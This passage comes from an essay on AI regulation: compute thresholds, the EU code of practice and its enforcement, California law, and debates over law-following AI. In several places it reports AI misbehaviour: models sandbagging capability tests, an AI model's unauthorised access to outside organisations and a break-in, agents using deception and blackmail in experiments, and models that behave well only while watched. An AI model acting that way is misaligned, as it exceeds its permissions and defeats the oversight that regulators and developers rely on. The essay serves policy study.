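| California's SB 1047, final version | 10²⁶, plus a training cost above $100 million | Model covered by the bill's safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |

The example model would therefore fall under the EU's rules for the most advanced models but not under California's. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and for generating artificial training data, so the model's total under EU rules could be higher than the rule-of-thumb estimate.

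*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Winter, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. Developers know before training whether they will exceed the threshold, so they can take precautions in time. Regulators can check the figure afterwards, for example against the hours of chip use that cloud companies bill. Training at this scale is also too expensive for universities and small companies, so a high threshold doesn't affect them.

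Crossing the compute threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but should not settle whether a model is safe. Pistillo and colleagues would not use capability tests alone as the trigger, because there is no standard method for them, a developer could train a model to underperform on them, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that there is none. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends using a compute threshold first and closer scrutiny second.

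A compute threshold misses some dangerous models. Specialised biological models, for example, may need little compute. In one experiment, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn, and in under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional.

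Critics such as Sara Hooker (2024) question whether reaching a particular level of training compute changes a model's risk. Algorithmic progress strengthens this doubt. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the capabilities of the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations 18 months later using a quarter of the compute, or 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the EU's threshold.

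Improvements after training cause a similar problem. According to the paper, current methods can improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Even a fivefold gain would make the example model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, although its training run stayed well below 10²⁶. Developers can also get the same performance from a smaller training run by using more compute when the model answers a question, for instance by having it reason at length.

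The authors accept all of this and recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin, adding other criteria, and authorising regulators to revise the number. They considered counting the compute used for each answer as well, but thought it might be impractical because developers rarely publish the data.

This reply is convincing if efficiency changes slowly, but less so if developers change where they spend compute. If a model's abilities depend heavily on how long it reasons, lowering the training threshold will mostly add harmless models to the list. Regulators would then need another measure, as they did with supercomputers.

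The right correction also depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to examine unfamiliar models, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. If the aim is to stop any model from helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo likewise wrote, in their own comments to a Californian working group, that different AI policies merit different criteria (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

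The EU can currently change its threshold more easily than California can. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission may amend the threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do it. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act. Thirteen independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Malta's data protection regulator in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Winter was one of the code's legal advisers and is not among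 the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

The safety chapter asks each company to write a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and how it will decide. Before releasing a model in the EU, the company must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them with tests and other evidence, and judge whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Four risks are always on the list:

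- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, monitors the model after release and tracks serious incidents. It must also run lighter tests throughout development.

A draft of the code listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that could create systemic risk, and the final text kept it, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. This is close to the idea behind law-following AI, since it uses human duties as the standard for a model without making the model a legal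 person. But companies only have to consider lawlessness when they look for systemic risks. They do not have to build models that refuse illegal acts, and lawlessness is not one of the four mandatory risks. The chapter does not attribute the entry to Winter.

The code also includes an instruction to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, a remedy that the misspecification paper recommends. The code's chairs worried about misspecification in the Act itself. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in a statement published with it that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

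### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, order changes, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

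The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies. These requests may lead to formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

In October, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

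Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models a company places on the EU market, while the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model that was still being tested. The code's commitments also cover development before release, but the code is voluntary.

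The AI Office may also lack the staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### US law and the case against more rules

The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, but California and New York do, according to the think tank Third Way. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has taken positions on both federal and state policy. Its article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that the US should offer China equal access to AI chips in exchange for an agreement that both countries slow frontier development. According to the article, China would have little reason to accept limits on AI research if a permanent chip shortage kept it in second place, but the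 US should keep its export controls until there is a deal, because they give it something to trade. The article acknowledges that Chinese systems could catch up or take the lead under such a deal.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain or set a minimum safety standard. In its guide to SB 53 for technical staff at AI companies, LawAI urges them to press their employers to promise detailed reports in their published safety frameworks, because the law makes those promises binding.

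The guide also concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably did not count as a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report. To count, an incident must involve death or injury, a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. If reporting is meant to warn the state before a catastrophe, this definition is too narrow.

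The strongest opposing view is that lawmakers should be slower to write such rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, rejects the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. It argues that "the future [...] must be preserved from the threat of law", and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how fear leads lawmakers to write bad and even dangerous rules.

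Winter's own historical cases give this view some support. In 1992, for example, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, which never became common, and a court later held that the rules did not cover an early MP3 player. Waiting might have produced a better law. The objection applies more strongly to rules that dictate how developers must build their models than to reporting duties, because a mistake in a design rule could block useful work for years. A badly drafted reporting rule wastes some time and money, but a state that receives no reports will learn little about the technology while it waits.

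## Disputes over law as a guide for AI: values, interpretation and reliability

Law-following AI (LFAI) depends on three claims that critics dispute: that law is a better guide for agents than the values their developers would choose, that an agent can work out what the law requires, and that training can make it comply.

### Law or the developer's values

An intent-aligned agent reliably does what its principal wants. Value-alignment adds ethical limits, usually chosen by the developer, that the principal cannot override. Law-alignment adds legal limits. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to evict a sick tenant in midwinter, which local law allows, and to backdate the notice, which is illegal. An intent-aligned agent does both. A law-aligned agent sends the notice with the true date. A value-aligned agent might refuse to evict the tenant, depending on what its developer thinks of such evictions.

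Winter and his co-authors think developers have a weak claim to impose limits of this last kind. Their example is Google's image generator Gemini, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. It also refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. The Fordham article notes that the episode was also a failure of intent-alignment, because Google said it had not intended these results.

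The article argues that law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, at least in a republic, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts review it. Lawyers broadly agree on where to find the law, in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, while ethics has no such list. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and courts can settle disagreements about them. The article therefore argues that alignment researchers should put law ahead of values where intent-alignment is not enough. It does not claim that law should be the only limit, or that agents should never reason about morality.

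Other scholars have since built on this case. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call law a "lower bound" that developers can supplement with other limits, and add that law has tested methods for weighing values against each other. By contrast, the original "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on which should take priority. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, makes the commercial argument that developers want to avoid liability anyway, so aligning AI to the law costs them less than aligning it to another standard. Neither paper is independent support for Winter's position, since *Legal Alignment* has 17 authors, including O'Keefe and Boeglin, and Kolt and Boeglin are affiliates of LawAI.

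The obvious objection is that laws can be unjust. Boeglin replies that people should then reform the law for everyone, and that its flaws are no reason to hold AI to different rules. This is a good answer for the ordinary defects of democratic law but a poor one where laws require discrimination by race, religion or sex, and Boeglin himself worries that AI might absorb such values. Human officials sometimes weaken an unjust law by quietly declining to apply it, and agents trained to comply would remove that check.

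A ruler who can change the law poses a related problem. In the US, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to reject such an interpretation. Law-following agents that would resist a leader who ignored the law might serve one who changed it first. They would still offer some protection, because passing a law is usually slower and more public than giving a secret order.

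AI agents may also influence the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines an agent that helps draft cryptocurrency rules and makes them lenient so that it can trade more freely. AI models have already helped write company rules, since Anthropic credits several Claude models as authors in the constitution it published in January 2026.

Law also permits a lot of harmful conduct. Boeglin thinks this matters little as long as agents act on someone's behalf, because that person can supply the ethical judgment that law lacks. But the gap is most dangerous when that person has bad intentions. Kolt worries more about scale. Lawmakers wrote existing rules for humans, and billions of agents could rapidly make small decisions that are each harmless but destructive in combination. He notes that corporations and governments have posed a similar problem for centuries, and calls law's record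 in dealing with it mixed.

An agent can usually respect both law and values by refusing whatever either one forbids, so the two conflict less often than this debate suggests. It has to choose only when the law requires an act that its ethical limits rule out, such as enforcing a discriminatory statute. Otherwise, the dispute is about how many refusals a developer may add to those the law requires, and the Gemini episode shows why that is also contentious.

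Researchers could measure how often law-aligned and value-aligned agents behave differently. They could also test whether users accept a refusal more readily when the agent gives a legal reason for it, as Boeglin suggests they might. But no experiment can show which limits are legitimate.

### Who decides what the law means

An agent has to judge whether an act is legal before any court has ruled on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, since this ties its behaviour to a human authority that most people in the legal system accept.

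Prediction works badly where no court is likely to rule. Many legal rules that bind the executive branch almost never come before a judge, and the authors admit that an agent could hardly use prediction to reason about those rules. This is a serious gap because they think LFAI matters most in government.

The agent must also make the right kind of prediction. It could correctly predict that it will escape punishment because it can bribe a judge, hide evidence or talk the president into a pardon, but none of this would make its conduct legal. The authors compare this to the problem US federal judges face when they have to apply state law on a question the state's courts have not settled. The federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule, but may not base that prediction on one of its justices being easy to bribe, and agents would need a similar restriction.

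Even a good prediction leaves some uncertainty, so the agent needs a rule for acts that are only possibly illegal. Boeglin reproduces a procedure from O'Keefe's 2022 forum posts:

1. If the act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
2. If it may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant facts to a human or AI legal adviser and asks what the legal consequences would probably be. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to its principal.
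3. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.

In uncertain cases, this procedure resembles the reasoning of Holmes's "bad man", whom the 2025 article rejects as a model. The article does not adopt the procedure, and it leaves open when an agent may do something it predicts could be unlawful, saying only that the answer is probably not "never".

In 2022 Winter published two works on AI judges: a chapter on artificial judicial decision-making and liberal democracy, and *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Nick Hollman and David Manheim. Boeglin thinks concerns about AI judges mostly do not apply equally to agents that judge their own acts. A judge's decision binds other people, so it calls for great legal skill and a fair procedure, while a law-following agent uses the law only to guide its own conduct.

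That distinction holds for a single agent. If it wrongly refuses a lawful request, its user can try another agent or do the task without one. The distinction holds less well if most agents run on a few models that interpret the law in the same way. Kolt warns that agents built on the same models may share the same errors. A mistaken interpretation would then stop nearly everyone who relies on agents, and they could not appeal it as the losing side in court can.

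Human judges could gain too much power as well. The Fordham article describes a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. It suggests sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from across the US. A panel would reduce the influence of one judge's eccentric views, but its mistakes would still spread to all agents at once.

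A bare prediction also lacks the reasons that a court would give. At the Cambridge workshop, scholars discussed argument graphs, which link arguments to legal conclusions so that a person can check each step. Researchers have used them to analyse US trade secret law and part of the European Convention on Human Rights, and are trying to combine them with language models. Published opinions are an imperfect source for this work because judges often deliberately leave out part of their reasoning, as O'Keefe and colleagues report.

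Someone must also choose a method of interpretation. An agent could follow the wording of a statute or its purpose, and the two can give different answers. The agent must also know which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possible criteria, including where the agent operates and where its servers, developer or user are located. If the developer makes these choices, it regains some of the private discretion that law-alignment was meant to remove. A legislature could avoid this by making the choices itself.

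### The problem of perfect enforcement

Agents that always obeyed the law would bring society closer to perfect enforcement, in which every violation is punished or prevented. People often resent such strict enforcement, even of laws they support. Zurich, for instance, scrapped a speed camera after it had issued millions in fines. The workshop report gives another example from European data protection law, where rarely enforced rules could have effects that legislators never intended if software monitored every website.

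Some lawbreaking also helps the law improve. Kolt fears that AI enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people who challenge a bad law would be punished before they could make their case in court. Winter and his co-authors agree that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

An agent that refuses to help still differs from a police officer, because it does not have to report or punish anyone and its user may be able to do the act without it. This difference shrinks as people depend on agents for more of what they do. The main proposed safeguard is to require obedience only to a set of important laws, which deals well with speeding and other petty offences.

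Limiting the set of laws helps less where a law is both important and vague. The workshop's case study was the law of war, under which an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to its military advantage. According to one government's guidance, that advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. An autonomous weapon would kill civilians unnecessarily if its standard were too permissive. If the standard were too cautious, the weapon might not attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers relying on it.

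Refusals can themselves break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women. It might then refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could be illegal discrimination.

Researchers could narrow this part of the dispute by giving AI agents and experienced lawyers the same cases, including questions no court has decided, and counting both the illegal acts the agents accept and the legal ones they refuse. The results would not show how much disobedience a society should tolerate, which is a political choice.

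### Whether training can make agents comply

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) makes the most direct critique of the 2025 proposal. She thinks the legal part is the easiest to put into practice, and she offers better precedents for "legal actors" than the proposal does. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners. They can have their own tax number and separate assets, and claimants can sue them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts work similarly. A regulator could likewise approve an AI agent before deployment and collect any fines from money set aside for it. The comparison is imperfect because people make the decisions for funds and trusts, while an AI agent would make its own.

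Her main objection is that the proposal gives no reason to think developers can train an agent to follow the law more reliably than to follow values. O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that current alignment techniques often fail even in the leading models. They argue for law on the grounds that it is legitimate and clear, but those qualities do not make a model follow it.

Boeglin does argue on technical grounds that statutes and court decisions give a model many worked examples of what is allowed. He adds that lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics, so trainers can grade a model's answers more consistently. As evidence, he notes that US appeals courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions they review. That figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. The larger problem is that his argument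 concerns whether a model can learn what the law requires, and a model that knows the law can still break it.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may find a loophole that defeats the law's purpose, much as a badly worded rule defeats its own purpose in Winter's work on governance misspecification. She argues that following the spirit requires an agent to work out what a law is for, and that this takes the moral judgment law-alignment was supposed to avoid. An agent does need some moral understanding to read the law, but it can identify a legislature's purpose without sharing it, as a judge does when applying a statute he dislikes. Law-alignment therefore still leaves the choice of values to the legislature, although it does not make the training any easier.

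She worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while someone is checking and stops when oversight weakens. She cites Anthropic experiments from 2025 in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, and often ignored explicit prohibitions. She also cites research that found models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, but the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that the underlying problem remains.

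Lack of legal knowledge is a much smaller obstacle for AI models than it was. The Fordham article relied partly on results for GPT-4, a model from 2023. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved quickly since then. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. GPT-5, also from 2025, scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, according to the workshop report.

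Such scores have limits, since test questions can leak into training data and the quality of a legal brief is partly a matter of taste. But there is also evidence that models judge as people do. Jurors deciding whether someone was careless give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and a study presented at the workshop found that language models do the same. Most scholars think that cost and effectiveness should matter more, so the finding suggests that models can predict human verdicts, including those that scholars consider mistaken.

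Researchers know far less about whether agents obey the law while doing other work. Kolt and colleagues point out that most tests measure skill at legal tasks, and that several compliance tests cover narrow areas such as the EU's data protection law and AI Act. Kolt describes newer tests from his laboratory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, unpublished when he wrote, which check whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive marketing or use copyrighted material without permission. In some cases, telling an agent to obey the law improved its compliance. This is encouraging for honest users, but a dishonest user would leave the instruction out. The improvement also suggests that those agents could have complied but did not do so by default.

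Developers could instruct their models to obey the law, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec tells them to comply with applicable laws, and the February 2025 version specifically bars them from directly taking illegal actions. Anthropic's 2023 constitution told Claude to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity. According to Kolt, the January 2026 version does not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints". He suggests that governments require such documents to steer agents more explicitly toward legal compliance. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every AI constitution could be made to start with a common section that overrides the rest, and Kolt proposes using law for that section. Written rules show only how developers want agents to behave, so the agents' actual behaviour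 still has to be tested.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need tests that agents cannot tell apart from real work, and would have to keep checking agents after deployment. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark to catch agents that obey only in some contexts, along with continued monitoring of deployed agents and limits on what they can do. Kolt expects agents more capable than people to be hard to assess even with good tests, since they might hide their violations, and he suggests using other advanced AI systems to check them. Researchers should also run the same tests on human workers, as Kolt and colleagues recommend. Nobody expects perfect obedience from people, and without a human baseline a regulator could not tell whether an agent that breaks the law in one task in a thousand does so more or less often than the employee it replaces.
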